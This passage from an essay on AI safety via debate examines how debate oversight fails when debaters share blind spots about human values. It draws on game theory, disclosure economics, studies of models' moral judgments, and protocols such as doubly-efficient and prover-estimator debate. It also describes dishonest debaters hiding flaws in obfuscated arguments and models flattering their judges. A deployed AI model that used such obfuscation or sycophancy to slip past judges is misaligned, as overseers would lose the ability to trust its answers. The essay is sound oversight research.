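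An ordinary Nash equilibrium doesn't describe such a player, so Halpern and Rêgo generalise it. They give each player a strategy for every game the player might take to be the real one. Each strategy has to be a best response in its own game, even if that game isn't the real one. They prove that every game with awareness of this kind has a generalised equilibrium.

In the care home example, a fully unaware Bob thinks he is playing the game in which neither debater sees the flaw. F is dominant in that game, so he always offers it. Alice does best by offering G and raising the objection, so F prevails only 10% of the time. In this model, the manager is much better off when Bob suspects nothing than when he knows the odds, because knowing them makes Bob cautious, and his caution makes it worthwhile for Alice to offer F.

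Halpern and Rêgo also cover players who suspect there are moves they can't name. Such a player adds a "virtual" move to its picture of the game and guesses the payoff, much as a chess program searches to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position. The more cautious Bob can likewise estimate how much an objection would hurt him without being able to state it.

### A critic without a plan of its own

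Alice causes trouble in this game because she can offer F herself. She can't do that in a proposer-critic format, where the proposer offers a plan and the critic can win only by defeating it.

Suppose G survives the critic's attack 50% of the time, while F survives 70% of the time if the critic misses the flaw and 10% if the critic sees it. If the critic sees the flaw, a proposer who knows these odds will offer G, since 50% beats 10%, even without knowing what is wrong with F.

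The format works less well when Alice proposes and Bob critiques. Alice then offers F, which survives 70% of the time. If Alice and Bob take the two roles at random, F wins 35% of the time, compared with 54% when both offer plans at the same time. Neither format helps when both debaters miss the flaw.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes missed flaws (agreeing with a wrong proposer) from fabricated objections (disagreeing with a correct one). Missed flaws matter more when verdicts serve as training rewards, because each one rewards an invalid solution. The stronger judges in the paper's tests also made this error more often than the other. They rejected correct proposers less than 5% of the time whenever they had a transcript from the participants.

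### The chance that both miss it

How much these cases matter depends on how often each one occurs. Let d again be the probability that a debater sees a given flaw. If the two debaters' misses are independent, both miss the flaw with probability (1 − d)². If their misses have correlation c, the probability is

(1 − d)² + c·d(1 − d).

The debaters' misses are independent when c is 0 and identical when c is 1. For d = 0.6, the share of flaws that both debaters miss is 16% at c = 0, 38% at c = 0.9 and 40% at c = 1. For copies of one model, c should be closer to 1 than to 0, but how close would have to be measured.

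Correlation hurts debate most, in relative terms, when the debaters are good at finding flaws. If each finds 90% of them, raising c from 0 to 0.9 raises the share that both miss from 1% to about 9%. If each finds only 10%, the same change raises it from 81% to 89%, so debate catches few flaws even when c is 0. The same pair of debaters could find 90% of the flaws in arithmetic but only 10% of those in claims about what care home residents miss about their old lives.

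Correlation also changes which plans the debaters offer. In the earlier cases, each debater knew whether its opponent could see the flaw. Suppose now that each knows only d and c, and that both offer plans simultaneously. With d = 0.6, a debater that sees the flaw does best to offer G, because its opponent probably sees the flaw too and could expose F. This uncertainty removes the temptation to offer F that Alice faced when she knew Bob couldn't object.

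Bob's choice is harder when he misses the flaw. If Alice misses it too, offering F rather than G raises his chance of winning by 20 percentage points, whichever plan she offers. If Alice sees it and offers G, offering F lowers his chance by 40 points. F is therefore his better choice if the probability that Alice sees the flaw is below one third. Given that Bob has missed it, that probability is d(1 − c). With d = 0.6, it falls from 60% at c = 0 to 6% at c = 0.9, passing one third at about c = 0.44.

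| Correlation (c) | Both miss the flaw | F prevails if a debater that misses the flaw knows the odds | F prevails if a debater that misses the flaw suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At low correlation, the risk of exposure can deter debaters from presenting F even when both miss its flaw, because each expects that the other may have seen it. As correlation rises, a debater that misses the flaw can increasingly count on its opponent to miss it too. Past the threshold, the risk of exposure no longer outweighs F's appeal to the manager, so debate fails to deter F as well as to detect its flaw.

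The deterrent depends on Bob being able to tell that F is the risky plan, which is a generous assumption. If opponents have never exposed that kind of flaw, he has no losses to learn from, and the last column of the table applies.

### Is the equilibrium theorem untouched?

A defender of debate could reply that none of this contradicts the honest-wins argument, which is about optimal play. A debater can only choose among the strategies available to it, so if neither debater can produce the objection, offering F is optimal, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

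The reply is right about the definition of equilibrium. When neither debater sees the flaw, both offering F is an equilibrium over the strategies available to them. If the strategies included every argument that exists, it would not be an equilibrium, because either debater could switch to G, raise the objection and increase its chance of winning from 50% to 90%. The theorem can guarantee the right answer in this larger game, but Alice and Bob can't play it. The theorem therefore remains true under this defence, but it doesn't show that the winning answer in their debate is correct, which is what people wanted from it.

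When debaters play an equilibrium of the strategies available to them, the winning answer is the one that does best with the judge against the objections they can actually produce. If both have the same blind spot, this is at best the answer they believe is best. That still has some value, since a debater that knowingly proposes a bad plan will lose to an opponent that knows why it is bad. Debate also doesn't create the shared error, because a single adviser with the same blind spot would recommend F as well. But when only Alice sees the flaw, the winning answer may not even be the one that she, the better-informed debater, believes is best.

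In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) build their model around the available arguments. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two biased economists must each cite four historical cases that support their side, and the politician checks them. Both sides can find four, so the politician learns nothing from seeing four cases. The politician therefore adds an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases to choose from is more likely to satisfy it.

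This can work well. Suppose one side has 32 supporting cases and the other has eight. The first can form 35,960 sets of four, and the second only 70. If the politician ranks all the sets at random in advance and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked one, the side with fewer cases wins about once in 500 debates. Heckett and Conitzer prove that, under rules of this type, the error shrinks in proportion as the deserving side's advantage in available arguments grows. It can shrink much faster if each debater knows which arguments the other has available.

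Their guarantee requires the deserving side to have many more arguments than its opponent. In their model, the true state of the world determines which arguments each side can make, but when debaters share a blind spot, the arguments also depend on what the debaters can think of. Two debaters that never think about the residents' daily lives might find 32 points for F, about falls, staffing and insurance, and only eight for G. The same rule would then wrongly choose F in all but about one debate in 500, and a rule that measured the available arguments more accurately would make this error even more consistently.

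*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that work on scalable oversight usually assumes people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. A shared value error is a case where the AI gets that function wrong. The paper argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned and they haven't, so theorists should focus on learning. At the care home, however, the manager, not the AI, knows that eating lunch in company matters.

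### What rivalry can bring out

Economists examined the same hope long before anyone proposed it for AI. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties trying to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. The information in their model is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but can't successfully misreport it.

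Even a single interested party may end up revealing everything. Suppose a seller can prove a product's quality, rated from 1 to 5. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, sellers of 5s will show their proof. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has a 4 at best, so sellers of 4s show theirs, and this continues until only sellers of 1s have nothing to gain from speaking. Economists call this unravelling. It depends on sceptical buyers who know what to ask about and understand what silence implies.

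Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker is neither. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need to know the relevant variables beforehand. This is the most encouraging result for debate, because players in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests. So the manager could forget about the residents' company and still reach the right decision, because one of the debaters would gain by mentioning it.

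The result covers facts that a party knows and might prefer to hide. Rivalry gives somebody a reason to disclose those facts, but it doesn't inform a party who doesn't know them. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe Milgrom and Roberts's model, full revelation requires that, whatever the true state of the world, some party wants it known. That party must also have the information. When Alice offers F against Bob's G, Bob would benefit if the manager learned about the flaw, but he doesn't know about it. Alice does, and she benefits from staying silent. When both offer F, neither gains from revealing the flaw, even if one of them sees it.

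Later work on unawareness distinguishes between what an audience hasn't thought of and what the competing parties haven't thought of. A buyer who has never thought of a certain defect won't be suspicious when the seller doesn't mention it, so unravelling can be incomplete. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) cites work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper on this failure. Competition can fix it in some settings. In *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, Schipper and Woo study voters who may not think about every political issue. If candidates can target messages at particular voters, the election result is the same as if voters were aware of every issue and knew where the candidates stood. Candidates gain by telling voters about issues on which their rivals are weak, but they can do this only for issues they have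 thought of themselves.

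## What makes an error about values hard for a debater to see?

A debater that never mentions the residents' lunches may not care about something people value, or it may not represent the fact that people value it. Only the second failure removes its incentive to raise the objection.

### Indifferent debaters still want to win

Suppose Bob is indifferent to loneliness but expects the manager to mind it. Alice has offered plan F, which keeps residents in their rooms, and Bob has offered plan G. On the earlier odds, Bob wins 30% of the time if he doesn't mention loneliness and 90% if he does. His own indifference doesn't affect either probability. Similarly, a barrister who doesn't care about birds can win a planning case by pointing out a nesting site.

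A strength of debate is that debaters only need to predict human values, not share them, and prediction is probably much easier to achieve.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Bob's situation. They put 300 moral and other subjective questions to four models and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. They told each model about a judge who was likely to disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty before retribution faced a judge described as vindictive. The models' preference for the judge's side, mentioned earlier, mostly disappeared when they had no description of the judge. Carro and colleagues reasonably treat this preference as sycophancy. The preference also means that a model will argue from a value it ranks low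 if it expects the judge to rank that value high.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they had believed beforehand. But when another model compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. If Bob is indifferent, he might therefore argue for the residents' company a little less effectively than if he were sincere, but he would still gain by doing it.

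In the experiment, the description told the models what the judge cared about, so they didn't have to work it out. Bob has no description of what the manager would mind if reminded of it, so he has to predict that the manager would reject this plan on hearing this objection. He can get that prediction wrong, or never make it, for several reasons, and whether a rival could benefit depends on the reason.

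### Ways to miss what people value

A debater is least able to see an error about values when it has no concept of the thing people value. Neither it nor its copy can object that an answer ignores that thing. An opponent could exploit the error only if its own training had supplied the concept.

Models seem unlikely to lack the concepts behind familiar values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on moral foundations, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into broad kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. Researchers have read these categories from models' hidden activations, though nobody had trained the models explicitly on them. If whole concepts are missing, they are more likely to be ones that people feel but seldom write about. The review also describes gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgments in particular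 cases, which suggests a more ordinary problem in applying concepts they already have.

A debater may know that isolation is bad for people and still read "meals on trays" as a catering detail, without connecting it to isolation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) looked for this failure in six models from 2024 and early 2025. Models and people were asked to list the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them and reach a judgment. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

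In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, the situations came from published research, where the writers had already made the moral features prominent. Four of the six models identified those features better than the human respondents, and none did worse. The second experiment used new situations, with the morally loaded language removed and the relevant features hidden among irrelevant ones. This time three models did worse than people and none did better. The differences were modest, and the researchers estimated that assessors would prefer even the weakest model's list to the human one about 41% of the time. The human answers were also hand-picked, and differences in style may have swayed the assessors. Still, the models no longer outperformed people once they had to find the moral features themselves. They were about as good as people at drawing conclusions from the features they had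 found.

A rival that makes the missing connection gains an advantage immediately, because the manager needs only one sentence. Even with two copies of the same model, one might make the connection by chance while the other misses it, since a model's answers vary from run to run. But Kilov and colleagues, who collected five answers per situation from each model, found them similar enough to use only the first.

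Newer models may do better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight more recent models 1,000 situations, with and without distractions such as unrelated stories, irrelevant details and old chat logs. The distractions often changed how many moral features a model listed but hardly changed what the features were about. This is good evidence that noise no longer confuses models, but weaker evidence about blind spots, because a model that left the residents' company out of both lists would count as perfectly stable. The researchers also used a dictionary of morally charged words to score the situations, rejecting those with too few such words and favouring the clearest examples. A falls-prevention plan written in the language of rotas and trays would probably have been excluded.

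### Noticing a value but underrating it

Bob may also notice the residents' company but think it too minor to mention. Suppose he has one statement left. He expects a complaint about staffing to win 40% of the time and one about company to win 30%, when the true figure for company is 90%, so he complains about staffing. A rival that put the chance for company above 40% would raise it instead and win far more often. A copy of Bob would make the same estimate and choose staffing too. With two statements left, Bob would probably make both complaints, so underrating a value does the most damage in short debates.

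Recent studies suggest that models weigh moral considerations differently from people. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared many models with a nationally representative human survey. The models relied on different moral foundations than the people surveyed did, and the gap was larger for more capable models. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion to descriptions of moral situations. Positive emotions made models more approving and negative emotions made them less approving, enough to reverse up to 20% of verdicts. People showed no such systematic shift. In this study, the more capable models were less affected.

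However, both results concern the models' own verdicts, and an indifferent debater can win without sharing the judge's verdicts. The results matter for debate only if the same weights also distort a model's predictions about people.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, come closer to testing prediction, because they asked five models to answer as particular people would. In their scenario, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models largely reproduced how people ranked the doctor's character across these choices, but did much worse on the motives people attributed to the doctor. The table shows how ratings changed, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

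| Motive attributed to the doctor | Change among people | Range of changes across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Hostility towards a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

In Wu and Dreher's study, people thought better of a doctor who spoke up, but they also suspected some malice. They didn't think speaking up showed a greater wish to help, whereas all five models did. In four of the models, suspected hostility was also less strongly linked to the judgment of the doctor's character than it was among people. The models came from different developers, so in a debate about how colleagues would receive a whistleblower, an opponent from another company might not have noticed the error. Wu and Dreher don't establish why the models erred in the same direction, and some of the difference may come from how models use rating scales.

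### Lessons from mistaken feedback

Developers usually train models partly on human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. If the raters for care plans were as busy as the manager and approved plans like F, both debaters would learn that people are content with such plans.

The ratings record what people approve of when nobody mentions the loss. Bob needs to know something else, namely how people react once somebody does. Perhaps 70% of managers approve F as written and 90% reject it after one sentence about lunch. Feedback on unopposed plans teaches Bob the first figure and tells him nothing about the second. If he assumes that a manager who approves the plan must have taken the residents' company into account, he will expect the objection to fail and won't raise it. The reward for raising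 it is still there, and a rival that had learned from the residents' own complaints could collect it. A rival trained on the same ratings probably couldn't. (If the manager would shrug off the objection even after hearing it, the error is the judge's as well, which is a separate problem.)

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe the wider class of tasks in which this happens. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though nobody can define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous ones are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, where someone must decide, for instance,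 how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The care home manager's task also fits the definition.

They argue that training on feedback removes the errors reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that reviewers miss. In an invented example, a model's plans contain 100 factual errors and 100 value errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the factual errors and 20% of the value errors, and each round of training removes whatever they caught. After one round, 10 factual errors and 80 value errors remain.

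| | Factual errors | Value errors | Value errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one round | 10 | 80 | 89% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 64 | 98% |

The plans improve from 200 errors to 65, but a reviewer who now finds almost no errors would be wrong to conclude that almost none remain.

Debate is supposed to help because an AI opponent might catch errors that human reviewers miss, but whether it does depends on what the opponent learned from. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents trained against the same reward model, the model that predicts human ratings, inherit its systematic biases, and that shared weights and training data make their errors even more similar. In the example, the 64 remaining value errors are the ones that feedback never marked as errors for either debater.

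### Errors of fact are easier to stumble on

Debaters can share factual errors too, and for the same reasons, but factual claims can often be checked in a way that doesn't depend on what either debater believes. In the cat-and-dog game that Irving and colleagues tried, Alice might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob might reply that it is a blade of grass. They can argue about the surrounding colours, but in the end Alice can reveal the pixel. Similarly, somebody can compare a disputed quotation with its source or run a test to check a claim about a program. A test can also fail when everyone expected it to pass, so it can expose an error nobody suspected.

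Bowkis and colleagues mention a mistake shared by an entire profession. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They abandoned this belief because of Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and then special relativity in 1905.

The manager could also try plan F for a month. If the home counted falls, the trial would look like a success. A questionnaire about loneliness would expose the error, but someone would first have to think loneliness worth asking about, and the debaters didn't. Choosing what to measure is one of the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues list. The best general-purpose check is probably to describe the plan to the residents and ask whether anything about it bothers them. Nobody has to suspect the flaw in advance, but someone has to be able to reach the people affected, and those people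 have to foresee how the plan would feel. Many questions about values concern people whom nobody can consult in time.

The line between facts and values isn't perfectly sharp. Some factual claims can't be tested in practice, and people notice some value errors as soon as somebody complains. But people are usually more likely to discover a shared factual error by accident than a shared value error.

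Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute left value judgements out of their 2025 safety case sketch partly for this kind of reason. They wanted questions on which they expected human judges to have less systematic bias, such as how a piece of software should store its working context. They reason that judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones would train the debaters to do the wrong thing.

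Buhl and colleagues explain that a developer could check the judges in mathematics by holding trial debates and comparing the verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well there may not do well elsewhere. In areas without known answers, the developer could look only for biases that are already known. Buhl and colleagues think moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research than in other areas, but they expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

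*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, makes the restriction look less protective, because AI research is also full of judgment calls. Debate breaks a hard question into easier ones, but some of these will still be fuzzy, and experts will disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking up the question is worthwhile as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true. Leaving out value judgments therefore removes only some of the questions on which debaters and judges share a bias.

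### How well do models predict moral judgments?

There is a good case that this difficulty is exaggerated. If Armstrong is right that any violation of our values could be explained to us, then a decisive objection to it always exists, and a debater that predicts people well, as current models do, should be able to recognise that objection.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, made by combining 37 behaviours with 15 settings. In the study, 555 Americans each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 then estimated the average ratings. It was off by 0.68 points on average and came closer to the group's view than any of the 555 people did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat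 at least 96% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were estimating an average while the people were giving their own opinions. Even so, a debater with this ability can predict ordinary social expectations better than most judges.

The remaining errors were correlated between models, at 0.29 to 0.60, so when one model rated a behaviour too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. The table gives each model's error for three scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did badly. A negative error means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

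| Scenario | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Mumbling at the cinema | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

A copy of GPT-4.5 could not have corrected GPT-4.5's error about waving, but any of the other three models could have. Only GPT-5 could have corrected the others' error about reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suggest that those models pictured someone absorbed in a book, while people thought of hymns and prayers. All four models misjudged mumbling at the cinema, which sounds rude but may be the most considerate way to talk during a film. None of them could have gained an advantage in a debate by pointing out this error, because none of them knew it was one.

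Other studies have also found that models match the overall pattern of human moral judgments better than the details. In Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), two older models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good actions higher than people did and bad ones lower. Exaggeration of this kind wouldn't matter much in a debate, since the models' ratings still showed which actions people approved of.

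A more serious limitation is that these tests name the behaviour and ask what people think of it, whereas a debater first has to realise that there is something to ask about. If asked, any current model would surely predict that residents would dislike eating every meal alone. It would very likely also mention isolation if asked to criticise plan F, because people have written a great deal about loneliness in care homes. The value errors that survive in debates between strong models are more likely to resemble the mumbling case, where a general rule is right but people make an exception they seldom spell out. Few studies look for errors like these. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios.

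A debater that could tell when its reading of people was unreliable could warn the judge. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 144 moral scenarios rated by 727 Americans and survey questions about family values from 32 countries. Models captured the spread of human opinion much better when asked directly what share of people would give each answer. They were also fairly good at predicting which questions people would disagree about, but their confidence was a poor guide to how far off their predictions were. A debater like this could warn the manager that people disagree about a plan, but it would often be as confident about a plan it had misjudged as about one it had judged correctly.

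## Can a debater win without knowing where the flaw is?

A debater that misreads what people value can't name the flaw in an answer, but it might still win if the rules let it search for it. An auditor who suspects nothing can catch a false expense claim by checking receipts at random. Theorists have designed debates that work in a similar way, though for a different problem, in which the debaters know a flaw exists but can't find it.

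### Knowing that there is a flaw, but not where

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could often produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error.

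Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, runs a standard test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. But if a debater could always tell which one was false, it could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. Factoring such numbers is so hard that widely used encryption relies on that difficulty.

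The honest debater can therefore say only that one of the two claims is wrong. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. If each side then splits its claims into smaller ones, the judge sees two long arguments in which almost every step checks out.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which gave the judge no such clue. Some honest arguments there had around 30 steps, with less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because it stays correct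 unless it contains many errors.

In the RSA example, the test gives the honest debater a separate reason to reject the conclusion, but the debaters in the care home have no such reason.

| | Does the opponent know the answer is wrong? | Does it know where? | What it can tell the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | Yes | Yes | What the flaw is |
| Obfuscated argument | Yes | No | That there is a flaw somewhere |
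| Shared blind spot | No | No | Nothing |

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn everything a model knows, and they deliberately set aside harm caused by incompetence. A flaw that neither debater can see therefore falls outside their aim, because neither has hidden knowledge of it to reveal. They also distinguish knowledge reached by reasoning in steps from knowledge generalised from many examples, and they say that debate mainly checks the steps. Much of what anyone knows about how people take to eating alone comes from examples, so even a debater with a correct hunch about the residents might struggle to turn it into an argument.

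### Writing out every step

One way to stop a debater from hiding a flaw is to make it write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose a game with three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
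2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods, and predicts a 3/4 chance that a person would agree. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

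The method is doubly efficient because it saves work for both the judge and the honest debater. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. When people's answers vary, that number depends on how much small shifts in those answers change the result.

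Alice can't obfuscate here, because Bob can see every step and each one is simple enough for him to assess. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument people could check might be far too long to write, even though an AI system may solve the problem quickly with shortcuts it learned in training. Alice could instead write a short argument and expand only the step Bob disputes. But then she could fill it with claims that neither of them can check, and Bob would again not know which one to dispute.

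The same post considers letting Bob test Alice with questions to which he secretly knows the answer. If Alice says she can tell which ranges contain a number's factors, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. This would expose a false claim of ability without Bob having to find the original flaw. However, the post also gives problems for which such questions are too hard to make up.

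Doubly-efficient debate still requires Bob to recognise the bad step. He has to predict what a person would say about each step, and the 2023 paper assumes that he can do this very accurately, an assumption that, according to its conclusion, "may attribute too much power to these systems." Suppose the care home plan includes the step "residents will be content to eat from trays." If Bob makes the same wrong prediction as Alice, he won't object to it. After training there is no human judge, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object, so they would trust the care home plan.

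### Putting odds on every claim

In prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob gives probabilities instead of locating a flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down further. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she correctly predicted the direction of the error, and Bob loses whatever she earns.

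Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and nine times out of ten she picks a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same again at the next level, he will typically be off by about one point. Alice gains very little from errors this small, so obfuscation isn't a good strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't find the bug but can see where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

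The rules could also let Bob cheat an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and depends on 100 sub-claims, all of which must hold. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false, with each equally likely. He is then off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim but completely wrong about the whole claim. To win, Alice needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if shifting the probability of every sub-claim by at most ε changes the verdict with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Alice's argument with 100 sub-claims has ρ = 100. A claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do, has ρ = 4.

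An honest Alice needs stability to win, but Bob doesn't need it to stop a dishonest Alice. The protocol rejects a true answer if the only arguments for it are unstable, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

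In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples that had started the discussion. An argument isn't stable if errors can accumulate in it, as in a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes thought the people in the physics experiments might have been able to build more stable arguments from more independent lines of evidence. No one yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

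Bob no longer has to find the flaw, but he needs to estimate well how often claims like Alice's are false. The proof shows that a Bob who can do this exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models for the two roles, but neither model learned its role, though the debates were too simple to test obfuscation.

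Even with a shared blind spot, Bob might learn from experience that one care plan in five turns out to be bad, and lower his estimate for all of them without knowing what is wrong with any. But he could learn this only from verdicts against such plans. If the judge never rejects one, Bob's experience will suggest that they are fine.

The proof also requires the debaters to have similar knowledge. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the method needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition, which two similar models could meet if Bob can see Alice's reasoning or the material she has read. The condition prevents Alice from hiding a flaw she knows about, but similar models are also the most likely to miss the same flaws.

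### Checking at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is or have good probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few errors would overturn it, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

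Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so she has wrongly counted at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds she counted, so each pick has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of hitting a wrong one, and a few checks are enough to make a false claim risky for Alice.

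Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the claim. A single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to rule out a mistake. The table compares this case with one where she says that 66 support it.

| | Alice counts 66 of 99 | Alice counts 50 of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest papers she must have miscounted if her claim is false | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that one random check finds a miscounted paper | 26% | 2% |
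| Chance that at least one of ten random checks does | 95% | 18% |

Under the protocol, Bob can win without checking the 50 papers if he shows that Alice's argument depends on every one of them. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and would fail if any one of them were wrong.

Their measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the stability measure ρ in prover-estimator debate. It is 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers and 50 when she claims 50 of 99. If Alice's current claim is false and her argument passes the sensitivity test, Bob's random choice lands on a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. He has to land on one at every level, so in a debate with d levels he catches her with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. If they repeat the debate on the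 order of ρᵈ log n times, where n is the length of the question in bits, he almost certainly catches her at least once.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run catches a false claim at least one time in 64, and 300 runs catch it about 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 99³ (about 970,000) human judgments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't inspect how they reach their answers. Any such protocol needs at least on the order of ρᵈ questions. For example, suppose a conclusion requires 50 claims to be true, and a checker has time to ask about only ten of them. However the checker chooses, it asks about at least one claim no more than 20% of the time. If that claim is the only false one, the checker misses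 it at least 80% of the time. Li and colleagues extend this reasoning to debates with many levels and show that it holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument.

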